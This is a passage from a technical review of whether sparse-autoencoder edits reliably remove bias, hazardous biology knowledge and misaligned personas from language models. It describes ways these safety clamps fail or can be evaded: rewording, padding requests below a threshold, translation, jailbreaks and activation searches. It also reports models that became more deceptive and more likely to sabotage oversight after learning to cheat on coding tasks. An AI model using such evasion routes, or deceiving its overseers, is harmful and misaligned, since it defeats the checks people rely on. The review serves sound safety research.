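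The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test that covers nine kinds of social bias. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. In another test, the model was asked for its position on abortion and immigration. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while an immigration feature changed it by only 3.9%. Turning down the anti-abortion feature and checking only the answers on abortion would therefore miss the effect on immigration answers.

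The most consistent reduction in bias came from turning up the feature "Multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the test. In preliminary experiments, however, prompts had effects about as strong and specific as steering. The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers.

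Anthropic's main explanation for the side effects was that the researchers had chosen features based on the text that activates them, which may not match what the features do. Arad and colleagues' results on output scores support this, and *Steering LLMs?* reports that a new labelling method made SAE steering perform as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the AxBench tests.

Better labels may not solve the problem if the model uses the same components for the bias and for legitimate knowledge. *GKnow* (2026) switched off individual neurons linked to gender in the language model OLMo and examined how it continued sentences that invite a stereotyped pronoun. Personal pronouns became less likely, as intended, but unexpected words such as verbs became more likely. A test that counted only stereotyped pronouns would show an improvement even if the model had stopped producing suitable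 pronouns.

### Removing gender from a classifier

The cleanest removal of a bias comes from a small classifier. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained one on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Marks and colleagues then applied a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

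1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. Inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data with those features still off.

The search returned 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. On a balanced test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the original classifier's predictions matched a person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. After SHIFT, its predictions matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

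Retraining was a hard test of the edit because gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. The classifier could have learned to rely on gender again if the remaining features had carried a usable signal for it. But its match with gender fell further, to 52.0%.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later critique, argues that the task was too easy. Biographies reveal gender through words such as "she" and "Mr", and most of the benefit came from ten features right after the model's input layer, where each token's vector depends only on the token itself. Deleting gendered words from the training data worked as well as the full procedure. The table gives accuracy at predicting profession, overall and for the worst-performing of the four groups.

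| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 input-layer features off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features off | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The result for deleted words comes from a classifier at an earlier layer than the one Marks and colleagues used. At their layer, deleting the words gave 86.5% overall. SHIFT also has an advantage that the table doesn't show. A person inspecting features may notice an unwanted signal that nobody had thought to look for, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the signal in advance.

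Later studies have repeated the basic result. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark and found that switching off features also improved a biased classifier built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time. Researchers have also tried separating other pairs of concepts, such as a review's sentiment and the type of product, but the critique of SHIFT points out that such pairs are far from the distinctions that matter for safety. Flattery isn't marked by specific words in the way that "she" and "Mr" mark gender, so success on biographies is weak evidence that SHIFT could make a classifier ignore flattery.

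### Tests that reuse the defining prompts

Most of these studies measure a disposition on the same kind of prompts they used to define it. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, choose the final ten, and measure how much steering against those ten helped. Vetter and colleagues chose features with 44 prompts from the same earlier study and measured misalignment on eight open-ended questions from it, with 30 answers to each. A rate of 1% therefore means two or three misaligned answers out of 240, all to the kind of question already known to bring out misalignment.

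The definition of the behaviour can be narrow too. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) looks for a sycophancy feature using two sets of prompts: questions to which "Yes" is the sycophantic answer, and personal disputes in which the sycophantic verdict is that the user did nothing wrong. The study selects the layer at which switching off the top feature most reduces these answers. A feature that merely made the model say "Yes" more often could do well on the first set. Using two different sets gives some protection against this, but neither tests whether a model will praise a bad business plan at length.

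Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that their 44 prompts missed some kinds of misbehaviour. On a broader set of prompts, turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas turning up a sarcasm feature did. None of the badly trained models misbehaved in a pattern that matched the effects of any single feature. A model with the toxic persona suppressed could therefore stop talking like a villain but still give wrong medical advice.

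Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. These models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, yet they had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active in one such model than before the training, so the change was visible in the SAE but not in the prompt scores. They propose using features this way, as an early warning. A developer who steered against the feature could not use the same 44 prompts to tell whether the deception had stopped, because the model already scored 0% on them before the edit.

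## Does the behaviour return when the request is put differently?

The behaviour sometimes returns after a very small change to the request. On multiple-choice questions about biology, an edit can suppress the right answer when the options appear in one order and fail when they appear in another. Rewording or translating a request changes the input much more, and researchers have seldom tested SAE edits against either.

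### Reordering the options

Farrell and colleagues clamped the evolution and natural selection feature, then tried the question about antibiotic resistance in bats with its options in all 24 orders. The edit suppressed the correct answer in 19 orders, but the model still answered correctly in the other 5. Across other features and questions, the number of orders in which the edit worked ranged from 2 to 24.

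A model that guesses should be right in about 6 of the 24 orders, usually between 4 and 8, and one that consistently prefers a wrong option should be right in none. A model that always answers "C" is also right in 6, because the correct option appears in each of the four positions in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. By this standard the clamp succeeded on the bat question, but an edit that suppresses the correct answer in only 2 orders leaves the model right in 22, far too many for guessing.

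The clamped model was right in 5 of the 24 orders, which suggests that the clamp made it prefer the letter C rather than a particular statement, though one question isn't enough to settle this. The model had chosen C when the options were in their original order. If it preferred the statement listed there, it should have failed in all 24 orders, whereas a preference for the letter should have made it right in 6.

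An overall accuracy figure can hide this variation. Suppose an edited model answers a third of all questions correctly when each is asked with its four answer options in one order. It might answer the same third of the questions correctly in every order, or it might answer every question correctly in a third of the orders. In the second case, a user could ask each question in all 24 orders and take the most common answer. If the model chose the right option 8 times and the wrong ones 6, 5 and 5 times for each question, the user would get every answer right.

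In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use the 24 orders only to filter the questions. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) is stricter. It treats each order as a separate case and counts an answer as suppressed only in the orders where the clamp makes the model choose wrongly.

### When the features don't fire

Reordering a request keeps the same words, so the selected features probably still fire on many of them, but rewording it can stop the features from firing at all. Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts only where a selected feature is active, so if none is active anywhere in the text, the edited model behaves exactly like the original.

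How easily a reworded request brings the behaviour back depends on the feature's sensitivity, which Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short extracts that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's score is the share of these new texts on which it fired. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, because a low score could then have meant that the description was wrong.

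Researchers tested 2,061 features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using new texts that imitated each feature's real examples. Most scored well. But of the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain this, because human judges in a blind comparison rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

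These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers excluded 79% of the sample by removing rare features and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, across seven types of SAE. The wider SAEs that Farrell and colleagues hoped would improve unlearning might therefore also miss more rewordings. Feature absorption, described earlier, is one known cause of low sensitivity.

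Even a sensitive feature gives limited protection against a user who keeps rewording a request. If a feature fires on 90% of similar texts and ten rewordings are independent, the chance that at least one fails to activate it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Clamping 20 features makes evasion harder, because a rewording has to avoid activating every feature relevant to the request. But the features may not fail independently, so one unusual wording could avoid several at once.

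### Below the threshold

Conditional clamping can miss a request even when the features fire. Muhamed and colleagues' Guardrails method, for example, clamps the features only when they fire on a large enough share of the tokens.

The best threshold in the label-based cybersecurity test was 20%. If the selected features fired on 6 tokens of a hypothetical 40-token request for hazardous information, the share would be 6/40 = 15%, which is below the threshold, so the method would clamp nothing.

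A user could also lower the share by adding harmless text. If the features fire on 12 tokens of a 50-token request, the share is 24% and the method intervenes. If the user adds 15 tokens of small talk that don't activate the features, the share falls to 12/65, or 18%, and the method doesn't intervene.

Short requests can also fall below the threshold by chance. Muhamed and colleagues note that if each of T tokens activates the features independently with probability p, the share of tokens that activate them has variance p(1 − p)/T. With p = 0.3 and a 20% threshold, about 11% of 40-token requests would fail to trigger the clamp, but almost no 400-token requests would. Real tokens aren't independent, so these percentages are illustrative.

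Muhamed and colleagues prove that their gate can reach every hazardous text that static clamping reaches while disturbing fewer harmless ones. The proof assumes that every hazardous text has a share that is either zero or above the threshold. The invented request, at 15%, breaks this assumption, and they acknowledge that the gate can then miss hazardous texts. The gate seems to have missed few WMDP-Bio questions in their main experiment, since accuracy fell almost to chance. But those are exam questions with technical answer options, and a user's request can be much vaguer or buried in a longer message.

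### Paraphrases and open-ended questions

A paraphrase test has to change the wording of a question without changing its answer. *SAUL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that doesn't use SAEs, includes such a test for TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. It uses one paraphrase of each question. Each paraphrase must have a different sentence structure, copy no more than three consecutive words, and keep both the answer and specific concepts, such as a genre or a nationality.

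The last rule would make this an easy test for an SAE edit to pass. Biology features probably fire on technical terms, so a paraphrase that keeps "antibiotic resistance" would probably still activate them. Someone trying to get around the clamp could write "germs that medicine no longer kills". A useful test for SAEs would include plain-language versions like this and record how often the selected features fire on them.

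Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, steered gemma-2-2b-it with one SAE feature for cyber threats and tested it on cybersecurity questions rewritten as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. The four kinds of jailbreak were obfuscated wording, role-play, instructions to override earlier instructions, and stories.

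SAE steering resisted the reworded prompts less well than RMU did. Wang, Li and colleagues' method, which changes the model's weights, gave accuracy 13.59% lower than SAE steering but only 2.83% lower than RMU. These figures rank the three methods but don't show how much of the suppressed ability came back. RMU also suppressed the ability better than SAE steering on the original questions, so some of the gap between them may not be due to the rewording. Features failing to fire on the reworded prompts may not explain the gap either, because the steering formula adds a feature's direction whether or not the feature fires.

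The kind of task can matter as much as the wording. On the BBC news articles discussed earlier, Guardrails almost eliminated correct answers but left more than half of the verbatim recall intact.

For hazardous biology, the evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. Farrell and colleagues also tried some open-ended prompts based on the same information, but only as case studies. SAEBench scores unlearning entirely by multiple choice. Open-ended tests would be closer to real misuse, since a person looking for dangerous information doesn't normally have a list of options that includes the answer. They could also make clamping look more effective, because recognising a correct answer is usually easier than producing one.

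### Translated requests

Translation changes nearly every token, so a clamp can only work on a translated request if its features respond to the concept in both languages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) examined frequently active features in Llama 3.2 1B across 15 languages. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, while features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. This suggests that the model converts text in different languages into a common form, then converts the result back into a particular language.

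Guardrails works at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it's 26 layers, where some features may already be shared between languages. But Andrylie and colleagues note that SAEs for this family of models were trained mainly on English text, and the papers used to choose the biology features and the Wikipedia text used to set the threshold are also in English. A virology question in Turkish could therefore activate the features on too few tokens to reach the threshold, while an ordinary Turkish sentence could activate them on enough tokens to reach it.

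Research on other unlearning methods gives reason to test translated requests. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) reports that knowledge erased in one language often remains accessible in others, and that the result depends on the depth of the edit. Edits to early layers erased the knowledge but also severely damaged the model's abilities in held-out languages. If early clamps do the same, a clamped model could fail translated biology questions only because it no longer handles the language well. A translation test therefore needs harmless questions in the same language as a control.

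In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting carried over to other languages very unevenly, and most strongly between languages with the same script or from the same family. Unlearning mainly affected the later layers and left the representations shared between languages largely intact in the early ones. Adding a single steering direction while the model ran recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

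*SAUCE* (2025) tests an SAE-based method with translated questions in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and reports that the method stayed relatively robust. This was probably an easy test, because the SAE edits the part of the model that processes the image. Translating the question doesn't change the image, so the same features should fire in any language. Translation would be a harder test for a clamp on a text model, because it changes the text that the features respond to.

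### A model that understands French but doesn't write it

A request can also use the same knowledge for a different task. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* examines this by suppressing features specific to one language in Gemma 3, then measuring how well the model produces, understands and translates that language. Ablating a single French feature stopped the model from producing French, but its comprehension of French and its general reasoning on MMLU remained intact.

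The study concludes that the ability to understand French and the tendency to write it depend on separate mechanisms. It calls SAE edits shallow because they change the model's output without removing its knowledge. It also raises the possibility that other edits to activations or neurons, and even fine-tuning, are shallow too.

An obvious objection is that the feature may only have been one for producing French. Andrylie and colleagues found most language-specific features in the middle to late layers, and the model may already have extracted a French sentence's meaning before then. Comprehension could then rely on features shared between languages, which were still on. It could also rely on the reconstruction error, which, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, no edit to features can change. On this view, the result shows what one feature does but provides little evidence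 about features that represent facts.

The objection is strong, but it also exposes a problem with how features are chosen for unlearning. Andrylie and colleagues chose features only by how often they fired on text in each language. Suppressing one language's features still made the model worse at predicting that language, with relatively little effect on others. The usual rules for choosing biology features are similar, so they can't show whether a feature helps the model understand biology or only write about it.

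*sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, a small project from an AI safety course, ablated one Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma-2-2b, and the model became much worse at answering questions about the books. Because there was no later layer to recall anything, the edit could only have changed how the model turned its final activations into words. Judged by its answers alone, the model would have seemed to have forgotten the books.

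The French result also depends on how the two abilities are measured. To write a French sentence, the model has to produce a French word at nearly every step, so a moderate push towards English could stop it from writing French at all and still barely affect a comprehension test. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tries to make this comparison fairer by switching off one component of a model at a time, scoring both abilities on graded scales, and controlling for how much each edit disturbs the model's next-token probabilities. According to its title, reading and writing share "a single entangled code", which would contradict the French study. But its authors withdrew two of the statistics from this experiment, so it doesn't settle whether the two abilities are separate.

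The French result may not apply directly to hazardous biology. On WMDP-Bio, the model only has to read the options and write one letter, and strong clamps still make it choose wrongly, so the clamps must do more than stop it from writing about biology. They may disrupt how it reads the options or connects them with what it knows, while leaving the stored facts untouched.

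## Can the behaviour be restored while the features stay off?

In most of the cases researchers have tried, the behaviour can be restored. They keep the features clamped and add a small vector to the model's activations, and the suppressed answer returns while the clamped features hardly change. The model can therefore produce the behaviour without those features. Showing that the model had retained the answer is harder, because researchers look for a vector that produces the correct answer, and the vector itself may have supplied it.

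### Searching for a way around the clamp

Cui, Shen and Yang published this test in June 2026, in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. They use only cases in which the unedited model shows the behaviour and the clamp suppresses it. For each case, they leave the clamp on and add a vector δ to the edited residual stream x′:

x″ = x′ + δ

The search starts with δ = 0 and adjusts it in small steps, using gradients to find changes that make the original behaviour more likely. The clamp stays on, the model's weights and the choice of clamped features stay fixed, and the length of δ is limited.

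These rules alone would let the search raise the clamped features' activations again. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues remove from every step any component along the clamped features' encoder vectors. An SAE computes the activation of feature i from wᵢ · x, so if wᵢ · δ = 0, adding δ to x leaves that activation unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the clamped feature has the direction (1, 0), and a vector (a, b) in the residual stream adds 0.8a + 0.6b to the logit of the right answer. If the clamp removes 6.25 units along (1, 0), the logit falls by 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. The smallest change that restores the logit is to add 5 units along (0.8, 0.6), but this would also raise the clamped feature by 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the search is constrained to leave that feature unchanged, it can move only along (0, 1). Adding 8.33 units in that direction raises the logit by 0.6 ×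 8.33 ≈ 5 without changing the clamped feature.

Avoiding the clamped directions lengthens δ much less in a real model, because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. If the output depended on a random direction in a 2,000-dimensional stream, 20 clamped directions would cover about 1% of that direction's squared length, and avoiding them would make δ only about 0.5% longer. Clamped features are chosen for their relevance, so the true increase is probably larger. But a search of this kind can fail completely only if the output depends only on the clamped directions, which is very unlikely. The length of δ is therefore more informative than the fact that some δ works.

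The constraint also allows the search to undo part of the clamp while the feature appears to stay off. A clamp moves the residual stream along a feature's decoder direction d, but the constraint only prevents movement along the encoder vector w, and an SAE learns the two separately. Suppose w = (1, 0) and d = (0.8, 0.6), and the clamp subtracts 5d = (4, 3). Adding δ = (0, 3) restores everything the clamp removed from the second coordinate without changing w · x. Some recoveries may work partly in this way, and measuring the features' activations wouldn't reveal it.

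### What came back

One of the four experiments uses a test from SAEBench in which probes detect a class, such as a profession in a biography, from the model's activations. Zeroing a set of features at layer 5 stops the probe from detecting its class. Without the encoder constraint, the search restored detection in 81.9% of cases on average. With the constraint, it restored detection in 74.9%, and the average reactivation of the zeroed features fell from 0.013 to 0.002. If the probes are linear, as such probes usually are, the search has to do little more than push a vector across a boundary, which requires no knowledge in the model.

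The biology experiment is closer to the practical problem, because it measures the model's own answers. Cui and colleagues clamped biology features and collected 91 cases where the clamp changed a correct WMDP-Bio answer to a wrong one. The constrained search restored 90 with no measured movement of the clamped features. The unconstrained search restored all 91 but moved the features considerably. Each question can appear with its options in up to 24 different orders, so the 91 cases could come from as few as four questions.

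In the third experiment, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul gave a ball to". The right answer is "Anna", and the score is the difference between the logits of the two names. Clamping features that pushed the model towards the right name gave the wrong name the higher logit in 37 cases, and the search reversed all 37. On average, only 1.6% of the clamped features became active again.

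In another model, the search also reversed nearly all the refusals caused by a clamp, but fewer of the restored replies resembled the originals.

Cui and colleagues tested how long δ had to be on six of the biology cases. The constrained search restored none of them when the length of δ was capped at 2, four when it was capped at 5, and all six when it was capped at 10. As a rough comparison, the evolution and natural selection feature discussed earlier reached an activation of about 11 on biology questions in gemma-2b-it. The recoveries therefore don't seem to depend on overwriting the model's whole state, although six cases are very few.

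A user could not do this by typing prompts, because the search needs access to the model's activations and gradients. It also finds a new δ for every input. There may be no prompt with the same effect: *Activation Flow* (2026) cites earlier research in which steering moved the residual stream to points that almost no prompt produces. Cui and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic for developers, and it is best understood as testing whether the clamp blocks every internal route to the behaviour.

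### The part the SAE doesn't describe

For the induced refusals, Cui and colleagues also examined which part of δ did the work. They encoded the residual stream with the SAE before and after adding δ. The difference between the two reconstructions is the part of δ that the SAE can describe as changes in its features. The remainder is

δᵣ = δ − (x̂″ − x̂′)

They then added each part on its own, with the clamp still active.

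| What they added | Cases restored, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| All of δ | 23 |
| Only the part the SAE doesn't describe | 23 |
| Only the changes in unclamped features | 2 |
| Only the changes in clamped features | 0 |
| All of δ except the largest changes in unclamped features | 21 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the clamp blocked a route that the SAE captures, and that the behaviour returned through the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the SAE misses. If that is right, clamping more features from the same SAE would not prevent the recovery, because the usual editing formula adds the reconstruction error back unchanged.

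But δᵣ is part of a vector that the search added, whereas the reconstruction error ε(x) is the part of the model's original activity that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The experiment shows that later layers respond to changes the SAE can't represent, but not that ε(x) already contained the suppressed behaviour.

An SAE may also fail to describe almost any small, unfamiliar vector. A feature becomes active only when its encoder reading rises above zero. If δ raises an inactive feature's reading from −3 to −1, the feature's activation stays at 0 and the reconstruction doesn't change, so the whole change counts as unexplained. Splitting random vectors of the same length as δ into explained and unexplained parts would show how much of the result comes from this effect.

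Separate evidence also suggests that the reconstruction error, ε(x), contains meaningful information. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives mathematically that SAEs underestimate features that overlap with many others, and miss some of them entirely. In one example, an SAE represents two features with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 as 0.2 and 0. Zeroing the first would remove 0.2 and leave the other 0.8 of its strength in the reconstruction error. Zeroing the second would remove nothing, because the SAE already represents it as 0.

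*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether a detector can tell from a model's activations that a document was part of the fine-tuning data. In the Pythia family of language models, detectors did worse when they had only the SAE's reconstruction, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error. Across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families, the error was more informative than the reconstruction. Differences in vector length, text length and vocabulary did not explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels did not undermine it.

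This result concerns the model's own reconstruction error, so it avoids the ambiguity in the refusal experiment. However, it shows only that a detector can find traces of the training data in that error. The earlier experiment with true and false statements showed that a model may make little use of information that a probe can read.

### Did the search find the answer or supply it?

The weights still store the model's knowledge, but it is unclear whether the model can still work out the answer with the clamp on, needing δ only to respond, or whether δ supplies the answer.

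δ could easily supply the answer itself. Specifying one of four letters takes only log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the search in the biology experiment directly rewards the probability of the correct letter. A vector can hold far more than that. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained single input vectors to make an unmodified language model reproduce chosen texts. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could encode up to 1,568 tokens from a book or up to 792 tokens of randomly selected words. The model could not have already learned those random sequences, so the information must have come from the vector. These vectors were more powerful than δ because they were inserted at the input and had no length limit, but δ needs to convey far less.

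A steering vector can even give a model an ability that works on new inputs. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples of how a small random network turns four integers into outputs. With the vector added, the language model could predict the network's outputs for new integers from the same range. It failed when the researchers added 0.5 to every integer, so the ability was fairly narrow.

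Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raise the same objection to tests that optimise a prompt. In earlier research, an optimised string of 100 tokens brought an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could have held them. That doesn't mean it did, because the earlier researchers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which don't reveal the answers to the others.

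Feng and colleagues tested whether an optimised string can carry information about the answers. They overtrained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio questions, then optimised a string on that model using seven questions. When they gave the string to the original model, which had received neither the extra training nor any unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried knowledge from one model to the other, as they suggest, or it may have helped the original model handle the multiple-choice format. In another experiment, such strings nearly restored accuracy when the researchers scored the most probable answer letter, but helped little when they scored text. Cui and colleagues' biology result also relies on scoring answer letters.

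Feng and colleagues recommend that recovery tests add as little information as possible. A test that runs a separate search for each question, with the correct answer as its target, adds a lot.

The most useful control would be the same search run towards a wrong answer. If a wrong letter needed a δ of the same length as the right one, the recovery would be no evidence that the model still favoured the right answer. If wrong letters needed a much longer δ, the model's activity would probably still favour the right answer. Cui and colleagues don't report this control, or one using an untrained model or a model that never learned the subject. Their six-case test of maximum lengths comes closest, but it covers only correct answers.

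Two related studies use controls that would fit here. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering vector with others of the same length, including random vectors and vectors made for different tasks. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with the performance expected of a model that never learned the facts. Models that looked adequately unlearned on the phrasings used in training still exceeded that level on new paraphrases, by an average of 2.82 nats (a unit of log-probability equal to about 1.44 bits). They had therefore kept some of the knowledge, and the comparison showed this without a search for an answer.

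Another solution is to find one vector using some questions and test it on others. A vector fitted to questions about influenza is found without using the answers about anthrax, and such facts don't follow from a common rule as the random network's outputs did. Success on the new questions would therefore be good evidence that the model still had the knowledge. Xiang and colleagues came closer to this design when they recovered unlearned knowledge with a single steering direction, although their models had changed weights and no clamp.

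### A classifier that never learned the class

Image classifiers allow a comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten data, which *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues should be the reference point for judging unlearning. Jang, Lee and colleagues included one in *Suppression or Deletion*, the study that restored forgotten classes by steering SAE features. They ran each picture through the original and the unlearned classifier, selected 20 or 40 features specific to the forgotten class, and changed their values in the unlearned classifier:

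f′ = f(unlearned) + 10 × [f(original) − f(unlearned)]

The factor of 10 pushes activations well past their original values. If a feature has an activation of 1 in the unlearned classifier and 5 in the original, the edit sets it to 1 + 10 × (5 − 1) = 41.

The retrained model shows how hard the results are to interpret. Jang and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large photograph collection and trained it on a standard set of small images, leaving out all the bird pictures. The model recognised 0% of bird pictures before the edit and labelled between 95.7% and 99.6% of them correctly afterwards, depending on the layer.

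Jang and colleagues attribute this to visual features that the network learned in pretraining and that later training didn't remove. That is plausible, since the photograph collection includes birds. But the edit also adds strong evidence of a bird, taken from a model that does recognise birds. Results for petrol pumps, another forgotten class, fit this second explanation. The retrained model's accuracy after the edit rose as the edit moved closer to the output, from 43% at layer 8 to 85% at layer 9 and 99% at layer 10. A high restoration rate therefore can't show that an unlearning method has left behind more than retraining would.

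The edit does not force every network to output the label. One method, EU-K, resets some of the classifier's layers, and its accuracy stayed at 0% wherever the researchers applied the edit. Jang and colleagues interpret this as real deletion. But if the reset layers come after the edited one, those layers may just no longer be able to use the restored features.

Adding the bird features to pictures of cats would help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier then labelled the cats as birds, the label would come from the edit and not from anything the network had detected in the picture.

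### A single number that can't contain the answers

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) includes a similar check in a study of very small networks. Each network compresses 16 inputs into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them, so the inputs have to share directions. In 100 of the networks, two inputs, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained these networks to stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing the other inputs.

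They then restored one number, the bias of B's output, to its value before suppression. Detection of B rose from an AUROC of 0.505, almost exactly chance, to 0.815. The bias is the same for every input, so restoring it couldn't have added information about which inputs contain B. That information must have survived in the network, hidden because the final ReLU had turned B's score into zero. This is much stronger evidence of survival than recovery with a δ fitted separately to each question. But the recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

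Another repair replaced B's score with its absolute value. This also raised the output, but it did so more when B was absent than when it was present, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. Testing only inputs that contained B would have made this look like a recovery.

Samanta and colleagues point out that the information about B had to survive while the encoder stayed fixed. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and a linear probe on the 4 compressed numbers scored 0.511. A more flexible probe still reached 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression, but adding a little noise reduced it to chance. Some of the information remained, but it was too weak for simple methods to use.

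A run-time clamp, like the fixed-encoder case, leaves the earlier layers unchanged. But it also adds a large vector, which was not added to these networks, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the same pattern.

### Compensation without a search

Language models can also preserve a behaviour without outside help when later components compensate for those switched off, which is known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer compensated. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have taught it to develop backup components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair in many later layers of several models and on a wide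 range of text, but the repair was incomplete and noisy.

The name-completion task shows how large the effect can be. In GPT-2 Small, the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and three attention heads help to copy it into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the lead only to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The lead also fell sharply when Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads and stopped the backup heads their method had identified from responding to the loss, by holding those heads' outputs at normal levels.

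Nobody supplied the right name in these experiments, so the objection to searching for δ doesn't apply. The experiments are good evidence that a model can have several routes to one answer. But the name is in the prompt, where many heads can attend to it, and a fact about a virus may have fewer routes. Self-repair also happens as soon as the ablation takes place, so if a clamp suppresses an answer, self-repair was evidently not enough to restore it.

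Backups create a problem for choosing features, too. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their solution is to remove the main components first and then see which others have gained influence:

score of u = (effect of ablating u after the main set is gone) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

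On the name-completion task, this ranking identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the ranking reflected more than a general response to damage. Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads, but researchers could try the same procedure on SAE features by clamping the selected features and looking for others that then matter more.

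Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components were opposing the main signal all along, rather than switching on as backups. Existing opposition should shrink in proportion to the loss of the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the loss reaches some level. They found the proportional pattern when they fitted straight lines to the components' contributions at three strengths of intervention. The lines predicted the contributions at two further strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, and all seven had been opposing the signal.

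The response is proportional only within the range of activations the model normally produces. Beyond that range it levels off, and a strong negative clamp pushes activations well outside the range. If later components respond to SAE features in the same way, their compensation would stop growing while the clamp's own effect kept increasing. That could be one reason negative clamps suppress answers that survive zero ablation.

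## Does the behaviour return after fine-tuning?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can leave out a run-time clamp, so fine-tuning matters mainly when a provider keeps the weights, applies the clamp itself and lets customers train the model on their own examples, without direct access to the weights or activations. This training could teach the model the hazardous facts, teach it to answer by a route that the clamp doesn't block, or shift its activations until the selected features stop firing and the clamp no longer switches on. Fine-tuning affects every later request, whereas the added vectors discussed earlier restore one answer at a time.

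### Fine-tuning under Guardrails

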